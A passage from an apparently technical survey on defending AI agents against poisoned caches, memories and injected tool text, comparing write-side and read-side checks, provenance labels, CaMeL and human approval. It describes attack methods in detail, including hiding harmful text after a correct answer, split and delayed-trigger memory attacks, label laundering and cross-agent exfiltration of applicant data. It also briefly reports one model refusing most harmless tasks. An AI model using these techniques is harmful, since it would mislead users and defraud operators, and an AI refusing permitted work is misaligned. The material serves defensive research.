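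Wu, Wang and colleagues did better with a read-side check that measures the perplexity of the cached answer given the new question. An answer about Mount Fuji, for example, looks improbable after a question about the world's highest mountain. The F1 scores ranged from 0.80 to 0.92. Precision depends on how common attacks are, so it would probably be lower in a real cache where they are rare. The check also has trouble with open questions, because an advertisement for an obscure headset is a natural answer to a question about the best virtual reality device.

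Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LaCache*, tested this check against attackers who optimised their prompts. Once an attacker had obtained the desired answer, victims' questions still matched the entry and passed the check in 41% to 72% of cases, depending on the attack. Liang and colleagues propose to compare the cached answer with the beginning of a fresh one:

1. The cache finds an old question that is similar to the new one.
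2. A small model writes the first 20 tokens of an answer to the new question.
3. The application compares the meaning of those tokens with the first 20 tokens of the cached answer.
4. If they are similar enough, the user gets the cached answer. Otherwise, the main model writes a new one.

In the main comparison, this defence let through 0% to 14% of the attacks and kept 93% of the legitimate matches. It took about 69 milliseconds per query. When attackers optimised their prompts with knowledge of the defence, 4 of 200 attempts succeeded with one type of attack and none of 200 with another.

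An attacker can get around the comparison by putting the harmful part later in the answer. Liang and colleagues tried a prompt that asks for the complete correct answer first and the attacker's text afterwards, and it succeeded in 17.0% of all attempts. LaCache's mathematical guarantee assumes that the first tokens reflect the rest of the answer, but this attack breaks that assumption. In the support example, the customer would read a correct explanation of the export fault and then a request to email an invoice, which the explanation might make more convincing.

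Checking the complete answer before caching it could cover this gap. The application has the whole text when it saves the entry, so it can refuse to cache any answer that contains an unapproved address, link or tool call. If the check raises a false alarm, the model only has to answer the question again next time. Combining this check with LaCache's comparison seems sensible, although these studies didn't test the combination.

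Wu, Ying and colleagues instead had a language model review every cached match before the user saw it. This reduced the average rate of poisoned matches from 66% to 27% but added a delay of roughly 0.2 to 3 seconds. At the upper end, the delay could cancel much of the time the cache saves.

### Checking before, after or during the write

An application can check text before storing it, after storing it, or in parallel with other work. For a cache, checking first need not delay the reply, because the application can answer the person who asked and hold back only the copy for later users until the check finishes.

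Storing first leaves a period when a model can read unchecked text. If relevant reads arrive at random at an average rate λ, and the check finishes after time t, the chance of at least one read in that period is

1 − e^(−λt)

If a popular cached question gets 30 reads a minute and the check takes two seconds, λt is 1 and the chance of a read before the check finishes is 63%. For a ticket retrieved once an hour, with the same check, the chance is about 0.06%. But if the company scans tickets only at night and the attacker submits one twelve hours before the scan, λt is 12 and a read before the scan is almost certain.

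The application can avoid this exposure by marking new text as pending and making every program skip it until it passes the check. This has the same effect as checking before storage, provided no program ignores the mark. The application should store raw logs before checking them, so that a failed check doesn't destroy evidence. It then checks the text before making the model's copy.

Running the check and the main model in parallel saves time. If the check takes 0.4 seconds and the model takes 3, the user waits 3 seconds instead of 3.4. If the check fails, the application cancels the answer, but by then it may have saved the message in the conversation history, or the model may have written to memory or called a tool. Cancelling the answer doesn't undo any of this, so the application should hold back all such writes and actions until the check has passed.

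If a blocked message stays in the conversation history, the application may send it to the model with the user's next message. A check that examines only the newest message would then pass the request, and the model would read the blocked text.

If the application searches the cache before running the guardrail, a match can bypass the guardrail. An input filter that runs before the lookup checks the new question but not the cached answer. The application therefore needs to check the answer after every match, or keep a reliable record that the answer passed under the current rules.

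### What products check, and how to find out

Shah reports that AWS Bedrock's guardrail did not inspect tool results in April 2026. A team whose guardrail doesn't inspect them would have to send retrieved text to a check separately. In Shah's tests, Azure's and Google's guardrails did receive the logs but missed almost every attack, so a team can't assume a product will catch attacks just because it inspects the text.

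For cached answers, GPTCache's developers accepted the filter from Wu, Ying and colleagues as a step users can configure, so a team can't assume that its installation runs a filter. None of these studies tested whether guardrails and agent toolkits still log blocked input or save it in a session.

A team can test how its application handles blocked text by adding a harmless, unique string to the guardrail's block list. It can then send the string as a user message and search for it in the application's logs, the guardrail's own logs, the session history and the caches. A second message in the same session shows whether the application sends the blocked string to the model again. Putting the string in a document and in a tool result shows whether the guardrail inspects them. To test the cache, the team can save an answer containing the string before blocking it, then add the string to the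 block list and ask the same question again. If the saved answer comes back, the application isn't applying its current rules to cached text.

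## Experiments that test both placements

Most of the studies so far tested only write-side or only read-side checks, so their figures can't show which placement works better. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of defence against the same attacks on agent memory and scored them the same way.

### How *MemPoison* plants and scores an attack

In each case, the agent already remembers some harmless background. The attacker's text then arrives as a user message, a tool result or a message from another agent. Later the agent gets a request that the planted text is supposed to affect. The 1,227 cases fall into three levels:

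- L1 (353 cases) plants one record that is harmful as it stands, such as a claim that a company's production service has moved to the attacker's address.
- L2 (253 cases) spreads the attack over several records. One might mention that there are two environments for deploying software, another that the new one is faster, and another that the new one is at the attacker's address.
- L3 (621 cases) plants a record that has no effect until a particular task comes up, such as a rule to send a blind copy of every month-end financial report to an outside address.

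Gao and colleagues ran the cases on ten models, from small open ones to GPT-5, with three memory designs. One design stores each message whole, another splits messages into single facts, and the third stores both the messages and summaries of them. The agent normally retrieves the three records that share the most words with the request.

The main measure is the behavioural corruption rate:

corruption rate = (responses that match the attacker's goal) / (all responses to requests made after an attack)

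This is an end-to-end rate, so the denominator includes attacks that a defence blocked or that the agent never retrieved. A program identifies corrupted responses by comparing their words with descriptions of the correct behaviour and of the attacker's goal. To test the program, two people labelled 800 responses. Where the two agreed, the program recognised all 193 corrupted responses and 229 of 238 clean ones, but it also counted as corrupted 63 responses that both people found ambiguous. The rates are therefore probably somewhat too high, though this should matter less when comparing defences.

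### Results for each level of attack

The write-side consistency check compares a proposed record with trusted memories already in the store and computes

risk = 0.45a + 0.35s + 0.20u

The value a measures how many words the record shares with a trusted memory, s measures whether the two differ on a detail such as an address, and u measures whether the record uses words such as "replace" or "switch". The check rejects the record if the risk exceeds 0.58. A claim that the production service has moved has a high risk because it shares many words with the memory of the service's true address but gives a different one. A record that shares no words with any trusted memory always passes because its risk can be at most 0.55.

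Another write-side defence uses a small model, Qwen3-8B, to judge whether each proposed record is safe to store. The model's input is the record, its source and a shortened summary of the existing memory.

The read-side defence, source-reliability retrieval, multiplies each record's relevance by a weight for its source before choosing the top three. The weight is 1.0 for the harmless background, 0.7 for user messages, 0.4 for tool results and 0.3 for messages from other agents. The defence doesn't look for signs of an attack in the text.

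According to the appendix, the combined defence consists of the consistency check, source-reliability retrieval and a write-side novelty filter, which rejects records with many words or addresses that the trusted memories don't contain. The table gives corruption rates, and its last column gives accuracy on the same tasks without an attack.

| Defence | Placement | Overall | L1 | L2 | L3 | Clean-task accuracy |
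|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 62.55% | 45.37% | 51.73% | 76.72% | 94.40% |
| Consistency check | Write | 20.09% | 4.77% | 22.54% | 27.80% | 93.71% |
| Model judge | Write | 17.84% | 12.11% | 22.42% | 19.23% | 93.81% |
| Novelty filter | Write | 43.39% | 41.07% | 20.41% | 54.07% | 94.02% |
| Source-reliability retrieval | Read | 52.42% | 43.70% | 17.04% | 71.79% | 93.98% |
| Combined | Both | 10.7% | 3.94% | 11.64% | 14.16% | 93.77% |

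Gao and colleagues conclude that write-side defences suppress L1 but have a structural blind spot for L2 and L3, where the harm appears only later. The rates that remain under the consistency check seem to support this, at under 5% for L1 and over 20% for the other two. But L3 attacks also succeed far more often when there is no defence, so it is fairer to compare how much of each undefended rate a defence removes:

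| Defence | Reduction in L1 | Reduction in L2 | Reduction in L3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency check | 89% | 56% | 64% |
| Model judge | 73% | 57% | 75% |
| Novelty filter | 9% | 61% | 30% |
| Source-reliability retrieval | 4% | 67% | 6% |
| Combined | 91% | 77% | 82% |

For L3, the evidence of a blind spot is weak. The consistency check does worse than on L1 but still removes 64% of the corruption, and the model judge does about as well on L3 as on L1. This isn't surprising, because a rule that sends financial reports to an outside address looks suspicious even three weeks before its end-of-month trigger. Source-reliability retrieval, which runs just when the trigger comes up, removed only 6%.

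The claim fits L2 better. The consistency check and the judge removed a little over half of the corruption, and source-reliability retrieval removed two-thirds. Many cases are variants of the same scenario, so Gao and colleagues also calculated rates that weight each group of variants equally. The order stayed the same, with L2 corruption of 22.7% under the consistency check and 13.1% under source-reliability retrieval.

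However, source-reliability retrieval does better without recognising that several records add up to an attack. An L2 attack needs all its pieces in the prompt at once, and the prompt has room for only three records, so pushing one piece down the ranking can be enough to break it. When every piece reached the model, 86.2% of responses matched the attacker's goal, compared with 37.4% for L1 attacks that reached the model. The advantage may shrink in an application that retrieves more records, because L2 corruption rose steeply when Gao and colleagues raised the number without any defence.

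The search method can matter as much as the defence. In a separate test with no defence and 500 older records in the memory system Mem0, L2 attacks succeeded in 38–41% of cases when the system combined keyword and embedding search, and in 8–12% when it used embedding search alone.

The L1 figures may understate how well a write-side check can work against crude attacks. Most of the candidate cases that human reviewers rejected were L1 attacks, often because the planted text was too explicit or too easy to detect.

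### Do the parts of the combined defence miss the same attacks?

The combined defence has the lowest corruption rate at every level. If its three parts missed attacks independently, the share of attacks that got past all of them would be the product of the shares that got past each one. For L1 this gives

45.37% × 0.105 × 0.905 × 0.963 = 4.2%

Gao and colleagues don't make this calculation, but their figures allow it for each level:

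| Attacks | Expected if misses were independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 4.2% | 3.9% |
| L2 | 2.9% | 11.6% |
| L3 | 18.3% | 14.2% |
| All | 11.7% | 10.7% |

The close match for all attacks together is a coincidence. On L2, the combined defence let through four times as many attacks as we would expect if its parts worked independently. The parts seem to have stopped many of the same fragile attacks and missed the same robust ones. On L3, the combined defence did somewhat better than predicted, so some parts seem to have caught attacks that others missed.

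A team that multiplied the overall rates would therefore get about the right total but badly misjudge its protection against split attacks. The results also can't show how much of the combination's effect comes from having checks in both places, because Gao and colleagues didn't report results for the consistency check with source-reliability retrieval alone, or for the two write-side filters without it.

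### Harmless updates that the clean-task scores leave out

Clean-task accuracy in *MemPoison* hardly changes from one defence to another, but the clean runs store only harmless background. The consistency check and the novelty filter admit that background without examining it, and source-reliability retrieval gives it full weight, so the clean runs can't show how often these defences reject or down-weight a legitimate update. Gao and colleagues set the adjustable thresholds to keep about 85% of harmless memories in a calibration set, which would mean losing roughly one in seven.

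Another test used a control that rejects every update, on tasks that needed a legitimate one. Its corruption rate was 3.7% and its accuracy was 2.2%, so a low corruption rate alone is weak evidence that a memory is still useful. The corruption rate was above zero even though no planted text could be stored, which suggests that the combined defence had little room left to improve on L1.

In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) measured what happens when true information comes from an untrusted source. The tests used Aegis, Karunanidhi's open-source memory system, which screens text before storing it and considers its source when ranking it. The attack consisted of 360 plainly worded false statements that contained no instructions and made up about 1.2% of the stored records. One said that a user had 15 playlists when the true number was 20. Accuracy on questions about past conversations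 fell from 85.0% to 30.0%. The write-side screening had caught 83.2% of indirect injections in another test, but it rejected none of the 360 statements.

On the read side, Aegis ranks records by a weighted sum:

score = w_s × similarity + w_t × trust + smaller terms

The trust score is 0.7 for ordinary conversation and 0 for untrusted sources. If the smaller terms are ignored, an untrusted record outranks a trusted one when its similarity score is higher by more than 0.7 × w_t / w_s, where w_t and w_s are the weights for trust and similarity. With the default weights of 0.15 and 0.60, that threshold is 0.175. The false statements repeated the wording of the questions, which gave them a similarity advantage of 0.32, so the default setting had almost no effect and accuracy was 31.7%.

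Raising the trust weight to 0.35 and lowering the similarity weight to 0.45 moved the limit to 0.544, and accuracy rose to 47.5%. Karunanidhi then planted nothing and labelled the records with the true answers as untrusted. With the new weights, accuracy fell from 85.8% to 4.2% because none of those records reached the prompt. Aegis and *MemPoison* use different ranking formulas, but source-reliability retrieval could have a similar problem whenever a tool or another agent supplies the correct answer. Karunanidhi suggests, but has not tested, limiting how many places in the prompt untrusted text may take. This would neither exclude it completely nor let it dominate.

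### The cost of each placement when nobody is attacking

*The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) tests defences on harmless traffic only. An agent read the first 150 turns of five long conversations, saved memories from them, and answered 255 questions. Bhowmik ran every defence three times and compared it with an undefended agent that used the same model, memory system and questions.

A list of suspicious phrases flagged nothing. A check on where each turn came from also flagged nothing, but it couldn't have, because the conversations contain no information about origin. The other two defences each asked the agent's own model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, for a verdict:

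| | Write-side anomaly check | Read-side reranker |
|---|---|---|
| What the model judged | A whole turn, with the speaker's name | One short retrieved memory, without the question or the original turn |
| Harmless items flagged | 9 of 2,250 turns (0.4%) | 169 of 7,650 judgements (2.2%) |
| Extra tokens | 1.5% | 3.0% |
| Change in accuracy, with 95% interval | +4.7 points (+0.4 to +9.1) | +0.6 points (−2.6 to +3.8) |

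The reranker withheld at least one memory on 14.9% of questions. It judges a memory every time the agent retrieves it, so it can repeat the same mistake. On average, it withheld each affected memory 2.4 times. The anomaly check blocked the same 3 turns in every run, for a total of 9 blocks.

Bhowmik found no loss of accuracy from either defence, but the intervals are wide. The reranker's interval includes a loss of two points, which would matter to many companies. The apparent gain from the anomaly check is probably noise, since blocking a turn changes which memories the agent extracts from later turns, and so changes the whole store. Accuracy on one conversation also rose by 6.1 and 9.1 points with the two defences that flagged nothing, because the agent had saved slightly different memories in those runs.

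To check the reranker's decisions, an outside annotator looked at 50 dropped memories without knowing how the agent had answered. Bhowmik decided the four cases the annotator was unsure about. The content justified dropping only 2 of the 50. Of the other 48, 26 were relevant to the question and 22 weren't. In 3 of the 26, the undefended agent had answered correctly and the defended one hadn't. If the sample is typical, about 10 of the 169 drops would coincide with the loss of a correct answer, out of 765 answers in total. The accuracy test was too coarse to detect a loss of that size, so the count of withheld memories is a more sensitive sign of harm.

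An earlier version of the study reported that the reranker reduced accuracy by 4.4 points. However, GPT-4o-mini had mistakenly been used for both reranking and answering in the reranker condition, while the undefended agent used Gemini. Bhowmik later ran GPT-4o-mini without any defence and found that the change of model accounted for 2.9 of the 4.4 points. The remaining 1.5 points had an interval from −5.0 to +2.0. No call had failed and all the numbers had looked plausible, so teams comparing defences should check their logs for which model handled each call.

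### Method and placement change together

In Bhowmik's results, the read-side check raised about five times as many false alarms as the write-side check, but the two had different prompts and inputs. The write-side anomaly check was prompted to judge whether a full turn was suspicious, and the read-side reranker whether a fragment was trustworthy. The reranker wasn't given the question, so it lacked the main advantage of running at retrieval. Bhowmik acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of placement from that of implementation and suggests giving the reranker both the question and the source turn.

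The comparison in *MemPoison* has the same problem. Its write-side defences examine the text of each record, while its read-side defence adjusts a score according to the source. The judge does much better on L3 than source-reliability retrieval, which shows that examining the text works better than discounting the source for those attacks. But the judge could also have run at retrieval, and might have done as well or better there.

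Karunanidhi argues that the defence against false statements has to run when text is read back, because screening before storage can't recognise them. Here too, the method differs along with the placement, since the write-side check examines content and the read-side check examines origin. The same content screen would presumably have missed the statements at retrieval, and an application could check origin before storage by refusing certain claims from untrusted sources. The result is strong evidence that this kind of content screening fails against false statements in either placement.

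*MAPLE-Guard* (Xiong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) came closer to isolating the effect of placement. It studied groups of agents with private and shared memories, using a guard that can act when an agent writes or retrieves a memory, when a private memory becomes shared, and when another agent reuses it. The paper compared this full guard with a version that acts only at retrieval but has the same risk scorer, the same information about each record and the same rules for updating it. In a test where a Gemma model chose actions in simulated apps, the full guard raised the paper's measure of defence success from 65.0% to 88.4% and reduced damage through retrieved memories from 21.6% to 0.1%.

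This is the best evidence that filtering only at retrieval can leave gaps that the same scorer closes when applied elsewhere. It doesn't show how much the write-side check contributed, because the full guard also adds three other checks and the comparison includes no write-only version. The scoring rules differ too. At retrieval, the guard blocks any record with a risk of 0.48 or more, but before storage it quarantines a record with a total risk of 0.50 only if the record's origin or history is also suspicious. The guard also adjusted its trust in each memory after comparing the agents' answers with the correct ones, which a deployed system usually doesn't have.

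*Decision Models as Retrieval Gates Against Injection and Pollution* (2026) also examines where to place a filter, in a collection polluted with synthetic documents. With two-thirds of the collection contaminated and no filter, 92% of the ten retrieved documents were synthetic and accuracy fell from 84% to 28%. Filtering those ten left an average of 0.8 documents per question, and accuracy was 23%. A filter that removed the synthetic documents before the search would have left room for genuine ones among the ten. Even a perfect detector would have this disadvantage if it ran after the search, although an application can partly compensate by retrieving more candidates.

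### The missing experiment

None of these studies changes only the placement of the check while keeping the detector, the stored attacks, and the false positive rate the same. Such an experiment would need four versions of the same application: one with no check, one with a write-side check, one with a read-side check, and one with both.

Every version should use the same detector, with the same model and prompt. At first, the detector should judge only the stored record, in the same format each time, since Shah's log tests suggest that surrounding text can hide an attack. The attacks should include single records, split attacks, delayed triggers and plain false statements. After a first round with fixed attacks, the researchers should adapt the attacks to each version separately, because the hardened prompts Pulipaka and colleagues tested sometimes became much less effective when the attack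 changed. The harmless data should include true updates from tools and outside documents, and questions that depend on those updates.

Equal false positive rates are hard to define because a read-side check judges several records for each question and judges the same record repeatedly. Bhowmik's reranker affected 14.9% of questions. With ten memories per question, its error rate would have affected about 20% if its errors had been independent. A fair comparison should therefore set the thresholds so that each version withholds needed information from the same share of harmless questions, and should also report how often the detector flags individual records.

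If a detector always classifies the same text the same way, it would reject exactly the same records before storage as at read time, given identical inputs and the same threshold. Any difference in harm would then come from side effects. With a read-side check, a planted record can influence a summary before it is checked, and the summary may pass. In *MemPoison*'s design with summaries, for instance, a summary that includes planted text gets a source weight of 0.9, more than double the weight of the tool result it may have come from. With a write-side check, a false alarm blocks a legitimate record, which changes every memory the agent would have built on it.

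A second round should give each check the information available at its placement. The read-side check would also receive the question and the other retrieved records, and the write-side check would also receive the document or conversation that produced the record. Comparing the two rounds would show how much of any advantage comes from that extra context. The second round's results are probably more useful to designers, since a read-side check in a real system would normally have access to the question.

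Both rounds should measure harmful answers and actions as well as blocked records, because the two can differ widely. In *SAFE-Mem*'s tests with GPT-4o-mini, a defence called DRIFT made planted text enter memory 38% less often, but the attacker's claim appeared in the answer only 19% less often. Another defence, A-MemGuard, did not change how often planted text entered memory, yet the claim appeared in the answer 18% less often. With the newer GPT-5.6-terra, A-MemGuard halved the rate at which the claim appeared in the answer, while DRIFT lowered it by only 6%. The experiment would therefore need several models, and several runs of the undefended version to show how much the results vary by chance.

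## Limiting what stored text can make an agent do

In *MemPoison*, about one attack in ten succeeded even when text was checked both before storage and when read back. An application can restrict which actions stored text can cause, and so limit the damage from attacks it doesn't recognise. The text's source must then be available when the agent proposes an action, which may be months after the text was saved.

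### Carrying the label from the write to the action

An origin label attached during ingestion helps only if every later step passes it on. Copying and chunking are easy because each copy or chunk can take the label of its source text. If a ticket contains both a customer's message and a staff reply, each part needs its own label. Summarising is harder because one sentence of a summary may draw on several sources.

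Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, give a rule for summaries. For each claim q in a memory,

authority(q) ≤ the lowest authority among the sources that support q

Their scale ranks unknown sources lowest, followed by external text, trusted tools, the user's history, user-confirmed facts and system text. When a trusted tool reads a web page, its output gets the web page's label rather than the tool's.

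The application has to write these labels itself, in fields the model can't change. A memory gets no extra authority from containing the words "confirmed by the user". Readable notes about sources aren't enough. In one set of synthetic cases, Xu and colleagues had the model write such notes into its memories but didn't check the agent's actions. Attacks succeeded 96.7% of the time, compared with 86.7% for ordinary summaries.

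When the agent proposes a tool call, a gate written in ordinary code, not a model, finds the stored records that contain the call's arguments, such as an account number or a file name. If several records match, the gate uses the lowest label among them. External text can support a call that only reads something, but calls with outside effects, such as payments and password changes, need a fact the user has confirmed.

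Labels also have to outlast the session. FIDES, the agent planner described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), tracks labels across tool calls, but *MemLineage* (2026) points out that FIDES erases them when the run ends. MemLineage attaches the label to the memory entry so that a later session can use it. Labels can disappear within a session too. *Compaction Laundering* (2026) describes coding agents that lose track of sources when they compress a long context.

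### New bank details from an outside email

Suppose an accounts agent reads the week's email and saves a summary. In one message, the finance manager approves a supplier's June invoice for $8,000. In another, an outsider writes that the supplier has changed banks. The agent writes in its summary, "June invoice approved, $8,000. Supplier's account now ends in 4471." Two weeks later, the finance manager asks the agent to pay the invoice, and the agent proposes a payment to the new account. Neither the messages nor the summary contains a suspicious instruction.

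| How the application handles the label | Label on the new account number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Saves the summary as the agent's own notes | None that shows the outside source | The payment goes to the attacker |
| Gives the whole summary its least trusted source's label | Outside email | The gate blocks the payment, but the manager's approval has lost its authority too |
| Labels each claim separately | Outside email | The gate blocks the new account, and the approval still counts |
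| Also requires a trusted source to confirm payment changes | Outside email until confirmed | The application holds the payment while someone phones the supplier |

The manager's request to pay the invoice doesn't confirm the new account, because she may never have seen the account number. The confirmation has to cover that exact account. Whoever phones the supplier should use a phone number already on file, not one from the email. This applies even if the email came from the supplier's real address, since someone may have broken into the mailbox.

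*When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) tested what happens when a false claim loses its low-trust label. The attacker told a coding assistant that a project had moved to a different database. When the claim arrived from the web with a low-trust label, the attack never succeeded. When the claim passed through a trusted tool and took on the tool's label, the attack always succeeded, but it never did when the claim kept its original label.

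Xu and colleagues also report that, in a test based on 3,680 web pages, their gate stopped every attack and allowed every legitimate action, while a prompt filter let 60.9% of attacks succeed. But the gate checks for a recorded confirmation, and in this test every legitimate action had one and no attack did. The test therefore shows that the gate enforces its rule when the labels are right, but not how often real tasks would have the confirmations they need. The confirmations were also a plain yes or no with no limit on the amount, so a false memory could presumably still get an agent to pay a genuine supplier twice.

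### CaMeL: separating the plan from the data

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), tracks labels within a task and also controls which model reads untrusted text. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe its parts:

- A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a plan as a short program in restricted Python. It never reads untrusted text directly.
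- A quarantined model reads the untrusted text and extracts values from it, such as an account number. It has no tools.
- An interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls. It stores each value with capabilities, which record where the value came from and who may read it.
- Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a Python function that looks at the tool, its arguments and their capabilities and then allows or denies the call.

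To pay the supplier, the program might look up the stored summary, have the quarantined model extract the account number, and call the payment tool. The choice and order of these steps make up the control flow. The attacker's email can't add a step, because the model that writes the program doesn't read the email. The account number is part of the data flow, where the attacker still has full control. Without a policy, the interpreter would run a correct program and still pay the attacker. A policy that accepts account numbers only from approved sources would stop the payment.

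Most evaluations of CaMeL use AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in banking, travel, Slack and office work, with attacks hidden in the text that tools return. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran CaMeL on the banking tasks with its policies on and off. *Kairos* (2026) and *SecureClaw* (2026) tested CaMeL on all four groups. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, divided each task among several agents, each running CaMeL without policies. The table gives results without CaMeL in brackets where available.

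| Test | Policies | Successful attacks | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garby and colleagues, GPT-5.2 | Off | 1 of 240 | 66.7% |
| Garby and colleagues, GPT-5.2 | On | 0 of 231 | 37.5% |
| *Kairos*, one of three models | On | 0.4% (28.3%) | 40.4% (87.0%) |
| *SecureClaw* | Adapted from the released code | 0 of 629 | 29.9% |
| Peters-Gill and colleagues, GPT-4.1 | Off | 0.5% (36.1%) | 38.1% (78.4%) |
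| Peters-Gill and colleagues, Claude Fable 5 | Off | 0.0% (1.5%) | 53.6% (69.1%) |
| Peters-Gill and colleagues, GPT-5.5 | Off | 0.0% (0.0%) | 73.2% (86.6%) |

CaMeL stops nearly every attack in these tests, but agents using it complete far fewer tasks. The drop is smaller for newer models. GPT-5.5's completion rate fell by about 13 percentage points and GPT-4.1's by about 40. Claude Fable 5 refused more than half of the harmless tasks, and on the rest its completion rate fell only from 91.1% to 84.4%. However, these three results are for CaMeL without policies, and stopping the bank-details payment requires a policy. In the banking tests, turning the policies on cut GPT-5.2's completion rate by almost half.

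The low attack rates without policies also depend on the benchmark. Garby and colleagues judged that in 97 of the 144 combinations of banking task and attack, the attacker needs a step that the user's task would never include. Separating the plan from the data generally stops those attacks. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, but Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger attacks might still succeed. AgentDojo also delivers its attacks during the task, so the figures don't show what happens when hostile text first passes through long-term memory.

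### What CaMeL leaves open

CaMeL can't correct a false fact in an answer produced without a tool call. If the planted support ticket contains a false claim that the diagnostics address has changed, the quarantined model may repeat the claim in its summary, and the customer may then email her invoice to the attacker herself.

An attacker can also influence which of the program's existing steps run. If the program issues a refund whenever a ticket reports a double charge, a false ticket can trigger the refund. The problem is greatest when the user lets a document decide what the agent does, for example by asking it to pay whatever a file says. Garby and colleagues built their own agent, Randori, with stricter label tracking, and attacks on it succeeded in only 2 of 1,296 runs. In both, the attacker had replaced the contents of such a file.

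The separation also fails if untrusted text reaches the privileged model by another route. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed this with three agents that each ran CaMeL. The first agent fetched job applicants' details from a database that contained an injection. A coordinating agent included a summary of the results in its message to a notification agent, which treated the whole message as its user's instructions. The notification agent's privileged model then added a step that emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

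Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and data between agents separately. No attack succeeded after that, but GPT-5.5's completion rate fell from 73.2% to 66.0%. An application that pastes remembered summaries into the privileged model's prompt would probably create the same gap. The application should instead fetch memories through a tool that returns them as labelled data.

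### Membrane: stored records as advice

Another way to limit stored text is to let a model read it without being bound by it. *MEMBRANE* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard model that decides whether a request is safe. Each record in its memory describes when to block one kind of harmful request and when to allow a similar harmless one. Retrieved records enter the guard's prompt as "non-authoritative context", so they can influence the verdict but can't override it.

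Choi and colleagues planted false records in a guard's memory at rates of 10% and 20%. The guard let through 2.1% of harmful requests with a clean memory and at most 2.5% with a poisoned one. The poisoning did more harm by making the guard refuse harmless requests. An attacker who could write directly to the store raised that refusal rate from 10.8% to 32.1%. When the retriever gave unvetted records a tenth of the normal weight, the planted records no longer reached the guard and refusals returned to 10.8%.

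These results are weak evidence about ordinary agent memory. The planted records turned up in fewer than 10% of retrievals, and a relevance filter removed at least a third of those, so the guard rarely read them. The guard's memory also holds only rules for judging whether a request is safe, and the guard can often judge that from its training alone. An accounts agent can't know a supplier's bank details from training. If its only record of them is false, the agent has no correct details to use, even if the record is labelled as advice.

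### Fewer powers and confirmation by a person

Least privilege means giving an agent only the tools and access its task requires. If the support agent's email tool could send only to the address on the customer's account, the agent couldn't have emailed her invoice to the attacker, even if it followed the planted ticket's instructions. A log assistant that only explains faults doesn't need the commands that LogJack's agents could issue. *Bounded Agents* (2026) designs its limits assuming that the model may already be proposing the attacker's tool call. It cites a competition in which all 13 leading models followed injected instructions, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts.

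Fixed limits can block legitimate work. *The Same Zero* (2026) tested a defence that included a list of six approved bank accounts. Attack success fell from 4.3% to 0.5%, but task completion also fell, from 86.6% to 79.7%, partly because the list blocked payments to a new landlord and a friend. The benchmark gives the landlord and the attacker the same account number, so no list of accounts could have allowed the rent payment and blocked the attack. The defence would have had to check whether the number came from the user or from a document.

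A person can approve the exceptions, as long as the approval covers exactly what they saw. In *PerMIT* (2026), an untrusted memory can become trusted only after the application displays it and someone accepts it. The application then saves the displayed text as a new record and leaves the untrusted original unchanged. For a change of bank details, the screen should show the old account, the new one and where the new number came from.

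### When labels are wrong

Any rule based on labels can fail if the labels are wrong. When Xu and colleagues forged 10% of the confirmations, 8.8% of attacks succeeded. When they understated the risk of 10% of the actions, 11.2% of attacks succeeded. Missing labels were safer because the gate treated them as untrusted. When a fifth of the labels were missing, no attack succeeded, but only 81.4% of legitimate actions went through.

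Software can also lose a label by mistake. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's interpreter treated an untrusted value as trusted once a program inserted it into a longer string.

One response is to take labels from the channel the text arrived through and keep them in a log that nobody can edit. Another is to prove that the tracking code is correct, as Garby and colleagues did for their own interpreter with a computer-checked proof. The proof rules out errors like the one in CaMeL, but it assumes that developers label each source correctly.

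### When nearly everything is untrusted

A support agent works mostly with text from customers, so a strict rule could leave it unable to do much. Labels can also lead a system to reject true information. In Karunanidhi's tests, the coding assistant's memory system that resisted the false database claim also rejected a correct update from a low-trust source.

Restricting only actions with serious consequences is part of the answer, because the agent can still use tickets to help explain a fault. When a restricted action needs a value, the application can use endorsement, which means raising the value's label after a check. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) requires that an attacker can't use the check to get a value of their choice approved, though they may be able to make the check fail. Looking up an account number in the company's supplier register meets this requirement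 if the attacker can't edit the register. Asking a second model doesn't, because the attacker could word the value so that the model approves it.

Randori lets its planning model endorse values, but the model must write the endorsement into the program before seeing any untrusted data. With the model MiMo-v2.5, Randori completed 64.6% of the banking tasks, compared with 54.2% without endorsement and 37.5% for CaMeL with policies. Endorsement therefore accounts for less than half of Randori's lead over CaMeL. Randori implements only some of CaMeL's policies, which may explain part of the remaining lead.

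### When people approve by habit

If an agent asks for approval 50 times a week and one request a year is fraudulent, staff will see about 2,600 requests for each fraudulent one, and many will stop reading them. Xu and colleagues did not measure this effect, so their results can't show how well confirmation would work after months of use.

The best remedy is to ask for approval much less often. If the application asks only about changes to bank details, and there are two of those a month, a single fraudulent request is one of 24 that year. Automatic checks against a supplier register can reduce the number further. For the remaining requests, the application can require something other than a click, such as a phone call to the supplier on the number already on file. The employee then doesn't need to notice anything odd about the request, because the supplier will say whether the account has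 changed.

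## Choosing a placement by cost, false alarms and missed attacks

Checks on stored text can run hundreds of thousands of times a day, so small differences in cost and error rates add up. The example here is a company whose index holds 1,000,000 chunks and gains 20,000 a day. Its customers ask 50,000 questions a day, and each question retrieves 10 chunks. These numbers are illustrative, as are the accompanying error rates, times and traffic figures unless a study is named. A team should substitute its own.

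### How many checks each placement runs

A write-side check scans the existing 1,000,000 chunks once and then 20,000 new ones a day. A read-side check runs 50,000 × 10 = 500,000 times a day. If both cost the same per chunk, the write-side check has the lower total cost after just over two days.

Let W be the number of new chunks a day, Q the number of questions, k the number of chunks per question, and c_w and c_r the costs of one write-side and one read-side check. The daily costs are equal when

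W × c_w = Q × k × c_r

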